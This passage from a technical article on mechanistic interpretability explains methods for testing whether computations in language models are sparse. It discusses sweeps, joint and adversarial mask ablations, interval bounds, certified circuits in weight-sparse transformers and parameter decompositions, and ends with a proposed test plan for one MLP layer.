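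One experiment kept a fixed fraction of each neuron's sources and replaced the others with their average values. With 5 percent of the sources kept, the altered input still distinguished tokens where the neuron was clearly active from other tokens, with a score above 0.9 in most layers (0.5 is chance). Keeping a random 25 percent gave scores of roughly 0.7 to 0.86, so choosing the right sources matters, but a fairly high score is possible without it.

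They then applied every neuron's mask in all layers at once, which lets errors pass from layer to layer. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, stayed close to its original value at moderate levels of masking and then rose faster. The table shows where this change occurred.

| Model | Sources kept when perplexity starts to rise faster |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and medium | between 10% and 5% |
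| GPT-2 large and XL | about 15% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | between 25% and 15% |

The test is harder for Qwen because its MLP layers are gated, and Knittel and Pfister masked the inputs of both the gate and the value.

This is good evidence that fixed sets of edges can preserve much of a model's behaviour on ordinary text, but the sets are large. A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small has 43,008 possible sources (33,792 earlier neurons and 9,216 attention outputs), so 10 percent is about 4,300 edges, far more than the 5 arguments of a readable function. Fewer edges matter at any one token. Knittel and Pfister estimate that if 5 percent of the earlier neurons are active, only about 0.5 percent of all neuron outputs contribute meaningfully, or about 170 in this example. Which neurons these are can change from token to token, as in the selector.

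The ranking can also leave out edges that are rare but important. A source that contributes 10 at one token in 10,000 and nothing elsewhere has a variance of about 0.01. A source whose contribution alternates between −0.2 and 0.2 has a variance of 0.04, so it ranks higher, although the rare source may determine the neuron's output whenever it appears. Removing the rare source would hardly change average perplexity. Knittel and Pfister acknowledge that perplexity can hide changes on particular tasks or inputs.

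### Transformers with most weights removed

Another approach is to train a model with few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In their sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero. A zero weight removes a direct connection for every input and for changes of any size, which a zero in a Jacobian can't guarantee.

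For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that still solved the task when they fixed the rest of the model at its average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted the training text equally well. The circuit for closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, and a second distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from that position.

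This circuit is a selector, and we can read the rule it uses. The opening mark can be at any earlier position, so a graph of connections between positions would need an edge from every one of those positions. The circuit needs only nine edges because the same weights apply at every position.

Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict mistakes on new inputs. To decide whether to close one bracket or two at the end of a list, one model averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. A very long list should dilute this signal, and the complete model did close long nested lists incorrectly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is stronger evidence for the circuit than good performance on the original task, because Gao and colleagues had not used these inputs to find the circuit.

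However, a small circuit for one task does not mean that the whole model has a small graph. The main parts of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the task uses only 9 of them. Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori, who found that circuits in weight-sparse models can be small and interpretable without being faithful to the model's computation.

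Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. The researchers have not yet scaled these models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

To learn about existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with maps that translate its activations into those of an ordinary one. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect, and they describe both results as preliminary.

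## How can sparsity be tested over a range of inputs?

We can test whether a computation is sparse by listing the supposedly absent edges and looking for a change that shows one of them matters. The weakest test changes one feature at a time. Stronger tests remove many edges together, and the strongest prove a limit on the effect of every change within a range.

### Moving one feature through its range

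In a sweep, we take the coefficients at a real token, move one input feature through the values it takes in ordinary text, and record how far each output feature moves. We repeat this at many tokens because the effect can depend on which other features are present. If R is the range of input feature j, and c is a context (the values of all the other features at one token), the edge from j to output feature i gets the score

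$$E_{ij}=\max_c\Big[\max_{t\in R_j}f_i(t,c)-\min_{t\in R_j}f_i(t,c)\Big]$$

We count the edge as absent if this score is below a threshold. Farnik and colleagues also used a sweep to test linearity, but they classified the shape of each curve instead of recording the largest change.

The largest change is more useful here than the average, which can be tiny for an edge that matters in only a few contexts. Unlike a mean squared derivative, a sweep also detects jumps, because it compares output values instead of slopes.

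If an edge passes in every sampled context, we can put an upper limit on how often it matters in the contexts we didn't sample. An edge that matters in one context out of 1,000 has a 5 percent chance of passing in all of 3,000 random contexts. So after 3,000 passes, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the edge matters in at most 0.1 percent of contexts. This holds only if the contexts are independent, so they should come from different documents. The limit also doesn't apply to kinds of text that are missing from the sample.

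The amount of computation depends on whether we sweep only the features active at a token or the inactive ones too. With 20 values per feature, sweeping the 32 active features in 3,000 contexts takes 1.9 million evaluations of the layer, while sweeping all 32,768 features takes about 2 billion. Someone who wants to steer the model by adding features needs to sweep inactive features too, at least the ones they plan to add.

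A sweep can miss a dependence if the output rises and falls again between two of the 20 values. It also can't find a dependence that appears only when several features change together. Repeating the sweep in many contexts helps with a product like x₁x₂, because the effect of x₁ shows up wherever x₂ is present, but it doesn't help with redundant variables, as in min(1, a + b + c), if all three equal 1 in every context.

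### Removing all the absent edges together

Edges can still matter as a group even if each one's effect stays below the threshold throughout a sweep. With a threshold of 0.05, we would discard 1,000 edges that each add 0.01 to an output, and discarding them all would lower the output by 10.

A joint ablation tests sparsity by removing all the supposedly absent edges at once and running the network again. The result includes the interactions between these edges, which Zhang and Wang's reliability score leaves out, but it gives only their combined effect. Measuring the interactions separately would require a number of Hessian calculations that grows with the square of the number of parts.

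Gao and colleagues tested each circuit in their weight-sparse transformers by jointly ablating the nodes outside it. They also did the reverse, removing the circuit's few nodes and leaving the rest of the model intact, which severely damaged performance on the task. Together, the tests showed that the circuit was both sufficient and necessary for the task. The first test alone would not have ruled out that another part of the model could also do it.

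Removing everything completely is only one of many possible combinations, and it can hide effects that cancel. Suppose that two discarded edges contribute +3 and −3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing one of them changes the output by 3. To find such pairs, we can multiply each discarded contribution by its own number m between 0 (removed) and 1 (intact), called a mask. The output then changes by

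$$3(m_1-1)-3(m_2-1)=3(m_1-m_2)$$

If we draw both masks at random, the average size of this change is 1, so a few draws are enough to reveal the problem.

Random masks work less well when there are many edges. Suppose that 500 discarded edges contribute +0.01 each and another 500 contribute −0.01 each. Removing all of these edges again leaves the output unchanged, and random masks typically change it by about 0.09. The worst masks keep every positive contribution and remove every negative one, which changes the output by 5, about 55 times as much.

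In a nonlinear network, we have to search for the worst masks. We can differentiate the error with respect to every mask, move the masks in the direction that increases the error, clip their values to between 0 and 1, and repeat. We use derivatives only to guide the search, and measure the error itself by running the network with the masks. The search may stop too early if it starts in a flat region, so failing to find harmful masks does not prove that none exist.

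### From gradients to random and adversarial masks

Researchers extended these tests to parts of a network's weights. *Parameter decomposition* writes all of a network's weights as a sum of components and tries to use as few components as possible on each input. For example, a component might contain the weights for closing a bracket and be unnecessary in a sentence without brackets.

Braun and colleagues proposed the original method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. It used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered for an input, kept the k components with the highest estimates, and ran the network again with only those. Training then adjusted the components so that this second run reproduced the original output.

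*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) gives three reasons for replacing this method. Each component took as much memory as the whole network, the results depended heavily on settings such as k, and gradient estimates are often poor approximations of a component's true effect. The new method changed all three at once, so its better results don't show how much of the trouble came from the gradient estimates.

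The new method splits each weight matrix into simple pieces, called subcomponents, that each read one direction and write one direction. A small trained network predicts the importance g of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

$$m=g+(1-g)\,r$$

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays intact, and one with an importance of 0 can have any strength. Training penalizes both high importances and changes in the network's output. A subcomponent can therefore get a low importance only if weakening it by random amounts, together with all the others, does little harm. In toy networks whose mechanisms were known, this recovered the right subcomponents, including in two cases where the older method struggled.

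Random masks were too weak a test for a language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that decompositions trained with random masks alone fail badly on masks found by a search. They therefore added such a search to the training and decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use over the whole text, and an average of 205 had nonzero importance at each token.

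With random masks, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had already reached after 27 percent of its training. With masks chosen to do damage, the result depended on how long the search for them ran. The table shows the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the masked model.

| Steps in the search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
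| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gives all 50,277 tokens the same probability has a divergence of at most 10.8 from the original predictions. After 160 steps, the masked predictions were therefore much worse than uniform guessing, even though the search had changed only the subcomponents with low importance. A claim that a decomposition survives adversarial ablation means little without the number of search steps.

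A good decomposition may not need to survive every possible mask. Networks can store more mechanisms than they have neurons, and the unused ones then add small amounts of noise that mostly cancel. A search over masks can keep the positive noise and remove the negative noise, as in the example with 1,000 edges. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring a decomposition to survive such a search would rule out ones most people would consider correct. They therefore make the search use the same values of r for a whole batch of text, so it has to find a fault that recurs across inputs.

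This restriction is sensible, but noise at a single token can't explain the damage shown in the table, because those masks were already shared across 128 passages of 512 tokens each. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is less robust than they would like and expect that much better results are possible.

Joint ablation also lets us combine graphs for single prompts into one graph for many prompts. Suppose components 1 and 2 are enough for one prompt, and components 2 and 3 are enough for another. If the components that each prompt doesn't need can be present or absent in any combination, then components 1, 2 and 3 together work for both prompts.

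Removing all the unneeded components together doesn't guarantee this. For every training example, we could invent a component that reproduces the model's output on that example, then add one more component to make the total equal the original weights. Every example would then need only one component, but none of the components would describe how the network works. The requirement about combinations excludes this trick, because keeping a second invented component would make the output wrong. However, the requirement doesn't guarantee that the combined set is small. In the selector with 1,000 data inputs, every new value of s adds another edge.

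The masks test whether a component is needed, but not how strongly one component affects another. Bushnaq and colleagues still use gradients to draw connections between subcomponents. They acknowledge the problem with saturated softmax functions, which can make their graphs of connections look too sparse.

For an MLP layer between two SAEs, we can apply masks directly to the edges. To compute output feature i, we replace each input coefficient z with

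$$z_j^{(i)}=m_{ij}\,z_j$$

where m is 1 for the edges in the graph and lies between 0 and 1 for the others. Each output feature needs its own evaluation of the layer, because the same input feature can have an edge to one output and not to another. With 32 active output features and 3,000 tokens, one set of masks takes 96,000 evaluations.

### Proving a limit with intervals

Sweeps and searches can find a dependence but can't prove that there is none. For a proof, we can calculate a range that must contain every possible value of a Jacobian entry. We choose an interval for each input feature, which together form a box, and then follow these intervals through the layer:

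1. For each neuron, find the lowest and highest input that any point in the box can produce.
2. Find the lowest and highest slope of the activation function between those two inputs. For a ReLU, the slope is 0 if the whole range is negative and 1 if it is positive. If the range includes both signs, the slope can be anything from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply each slope range by the weights on the path from the input feature to the output feature, and add up the results over all neurons.

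If the largest absolute value in the final range is L and the input feature's interval has width d, moving that feature alone changes the output by at most Ld. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) proves that the slope range in step 2 is the narrowest valid one and uses a version of the mean value theorem that also covers the kinks of ReLUs.

For example, take a layer with two neurons and one output:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.1a+b+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(0.1a+b-2)$$

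Let a and b each lie between 0 and 2, and call an edge weak if it can't change the output by more than 0.25.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 to 3.2 | −2 to 0.2 | |
| Slope of the ReLU | 1 | 0 to 1 | |
| Contribution to the slope in a | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Contribution to the slope in b | 1 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 |

Moving a by 2 can change y by at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so we have certified that the edge from a is weak everywhere in the box. The limit for b is 1 × 2 = 2, so we can't certify that the edge from b is weak. That edge is in fact strong, because lowering b from 2 to 0 at a = 1 lowers y from 3 to 1.1.

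The Jacobian at a = 1 and b = 2 shows neither edge, because both neurons are on and their slopes cancel. It is the same for a weak edge and a strong one, while the interval calculation distinguishes them.

Failing to certify an edge doesn't prove that the edge is strong. For example, y = ReLU(a − 1) − ReLU(a − 1), the difference between two identical neurons, is always 0. But for a between 0 and 2, the calculation gives each neuron a slope between 0 and 1 and combines the slopes as if they could differ, so the slope of y appears to lie between −1 and 1. Splitting the box at a = 1 fixes this, because both slopes are 0 on one side and 1 on the other.

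Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, reduce this kind of error in networks with several layers. Suppose that the derivative J of the later layers lies between −1.5 and 1.5, and an uncertain ReLU multiplies it by something between 0 and 1. A plain interval for the product runs from −1.5 to 1.5 and keeps no record of J. They instead keep two lines:

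$$0.5J-0.75\;\le\;\text{product}\;\le\;0.5J+0.75$$

For any given J, the gap between the lines is 1.5, half the width of the plain interval. If there is time left, they also split each uncertain neuron into an on case and an off case.

Even these bounds become loose as networks grow. Shi and colleagues compared methods for bounding the largest total response of a small three-layer network. With 32 neurons per hidden layer, the exact value was 12.13 and their bound was 12.28 before they split any neurons. With 128 neurons, the exact method did not finish within 1,000 seconds, and the best bounds were 28.7 with their method and 47.2 with an older one based on plain intervals. For a six-layer image classifier, their average bound was about 25,000, compared with 714,000 for the older method. A bound of 25,000 still allows an output to change by 25 when every pixel changes by 0.001.

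A single MLP layer between two SAEs is easier, at least if only one feature changes. The second derivative of GELU never exceeds about 0.8, so if that feature shifts a GELU neuron's input by 0.05, the neuron's slope changes by at most 0.04. The slope ranges are then narrow, and the bound should be fairly tight. But if 32 features change and each can shift the input by 0.05, the total shift can reach 1.6. The limit on the slope's change is then 1.28, which is more than the whole range of GELU slopes (from −0.13 to 1.13), so it doesn't rule out any slope.

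Bounds are therefore most useful as certified sweeps. Shi and colleagues ran one on a network that predicts from census data whether a person has a high income. For each of 100 people, they varied one variable from its lowest to its highest value in the data, held the others fixed, and checked whether the bounds on the derivative had the same sign. They proved that the prediction always rises with weekly working hours for 98 people and with age for 40. To test sparsity, we would instead check whether both bounds are close to zero. Unlike an ordinary sweep, this covers every value between the ends, but only for the contexts tested.

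TopK selection needs an extra step because it can make an output jump. We can bound the scores of all the output features over the range. If a feature's lowest possible score is higher than the highest possible scores of all but k − 1 of the other features, it stays selected throughout, and the bound on its score also holds for its coefficient. If this check fails, the bound holds only for the score.

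### Circuits with guarantees

Two papers from 2026 offer different guarantees for whole circuits. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's output for every input in a region. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network, give both the same input, and use a verification program to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than a chosen tolerance. To find a circuit, they go through the network's parts one by one and remove each part if the proof still succeeds without it.

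They compared these circuits with those the same procedure produced when it checked only sampled inputs. The parts are neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets.

| Images | Parts, sampled | Sampled circuits that hold over the region | Parts, certified | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
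| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (taxiing aircraft) | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than half a second per circuit. The certified circuits pass the test by construction, but most of the sampled circuits fail it, even though they needed only a few more parts to pass. The parts that sampling wrongly discarded are like edges that a Jacobian leaves out.

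In another experiment, Hadad and colleagues held the input fixed and let the removed parts take any values that inputs in a region could produce. Circuits found by setting the removed parts to zero or to their averages passed this test in 33 to 63 percent of cases, although they were about as large as the certified circuits.

Hadad and colleagues also show that a circuit can look minimal when it isn't. Their example is x₂ XOR x₁ XOR x₁, where XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. This expression always equals x₂. Removing any one of the three terms can change the output, so all three seem necessary when tested one at a time, but removing both copies of x₁ never changes it. Testing one edge at a time can therefore overcount edges as well as miss them.

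All of these experiments used small image classifiers, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification programs can't yet handle the most capable models. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) covers larger models, including ResNet-101 for images and GPT-2 small for text, but provides a different guarantee, that the circuit stays the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r of the examples used to find it.

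To get this guarantee, they run an existing method for finding circuits on 1,000 random subsets of the examples. With their usual settings for images, each subset leaves out an example with a probability of 0.6, and a part enters the circuit only if the method selects it more than 95 percent of the time. The number of changes covered is

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

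where τ is the required share of selections, p is the probability of leaving out an example, and the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6 the fraction is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one changed example. Larger sets of examples allow a higher p, and Anani and colleagues report values of r up to 59. The guarantee has a confidence of 99.9 percent, and reusing calculations between subsets keeps the running time at about 2.4 times that of the original method.

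The resulting circuits are often smaller. On the name task, GPT-2 small reached full accuracy with 12.9 percent of its edges, compared with 30 percent for the original method, so some edges in the larger circuit were probably included only because of the particular examples used. However, Anani and colleagues tuned the settings for each language task and report the best result.

However, a stable circuit can still leave out important edges. For language models, the underlying method ranks edges by integrated gradients. If that ranking puts an important edge too low in all 1,000 subsets, the procedure certifies that the edge stays out of the circuit. The certificate shows that the choice of examples hardly affects which edges are kept, but not that the discarded edges have little effect over a range of inputs.

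### Do wide ranges include impossible activations?

One objection to any test that moves features away from their observed values is that the model never produces the resulting activations. If two features always have equal coefficients in ordinary text, a box that lets each vary independently from 0 to 5 consists almost entirely of combinations that never occur in that text. An edge that matters only for those combinations plays no part in how the model handles ordinary text. Activations built from SAE features can also lack the plateaus that surround real ones, so a test might find strong effects that real activations would not show.

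The objection also applies to removing parts of the network. Hadad and colleagues set removed parts to zero when they certify circuits over a region of inputs, though they note that other researchers have criticized this because the network may never have seen such values in training. Their test with reachable values avoids this problem, but their proof that removing parts one by one leads to a properly minimal circuit also assumes that any mixture of one input's activations with another's is reachable. That assumption is false when two features are always equal.

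But a narrow range can miss inputs that matter. Suppose we set a feature's range by its largest coefficient in 10,000 tokens. If tokens are independent, about 100 of the next million will have a larger coefficient. Users also write prompts that a sample of ordinary text doesn't contain, and attackers search for such prompts. The very long lists that made Gao and colleagues' model close brackets incorrectly are one example of these unusual inputs.

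It is better to start with a wide range, because an edge that stays below the threshold over that range also does so over every narrower range inside it. If the edge exceeds the threshold, we can search for a prompt that makes it do so. Finding one would show that this can happen on real inputs, even if rarely. If a long search finds none, the edge is probably unimportant for the model's normal behaviour, though it may still matter to someone who edits activations directly.

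Bushnaq and colleagues similarly suggest choosing ablations by considering which combinations of components we might realistically want to remove, and on what data. Someone who plans to delete a model's knowledge of biology should test that deletion on text about other subjects, but doesn't need a guarantee for every combination of 10,000 subcomponents.

### A test plan for one MLP layer

A researcher can make almost any layer look sparse by raising the threshold or narrowing the range after seeing the results, so the plan below fixes both in advance. It is for a layer between two TopK SAEs with 32 active features on each side. The numbers are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

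1. Choose the edges on one set of documents and run all tests on another. For a claim of global sparsity, the list of edges must be the same for every token.
2. Set each input feature's range from 0 to its largest coefficient in 10 million tokens. Repeat the tests with the upper end 50 percent higher, and report both results.
3. Set the threshold for a single edge at 1 percent of the output feature's median coefficient when it is active. This makes the result independent of the scale of the features. Since 31 discarded edges could together reach 31 percent, set a separate threshold of 10 percent for removing them jointly.
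4. Draw 3,000 contexts from different documents. Add a separate group of unusual ones, such as computer code, other languages, very long lists and known adversarial prompts, and report that group separately so that its failures don't disappear in an average.
5. Sweep every active input feature over 20 values in each context. Record the output scores before TopK selection and the coefficients after it, to separate gradual changes from jumps. For features that someone plans to add to the model, also sweep them where they are absent.
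6. Calculate interval bounds for the discarded edges that pass the sweep, moving one feature at a time. Report how many edges the bounds certify and leave the others marked as tested but unproven.
7. Remove all the discarded edges together, first completely and then with 100 sets of random masks. Then search for harmful masks, shared across a batch of text, and report the error after 20, 80 and 320 steps. Compare each result with the complete graph between the same SAEs, so that errors in the rebuilt activations don't count against the edges.
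8. Repeat step 7 with a graph that has the same number of randomly chosen edges. If the random graph also passes, the test is too easy to support a claim about the chosen edges.

For the 3,000 main contexts, the sweeps require about 1.9 million evaluations of the layer and the random masks require 9.6 million. A search with 320 steps adds about 31 million evaluations, each with a backward pass. This is manageable because each evaluation runs only one layer.

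The plan should also say which claim each result supports. If most edges stay below the threshold in step 5, the layer is sparse over the stated range when one feature changes at a time. If one short list of edges also passes step 7, that list is enough for the tested kinds of text, at least against the masks the search found. If the list passes with random masks but fails after 80 steps of the search, the researcher should keep the same threshold, report the failure, and look for prompts or planned edits that would cause it.
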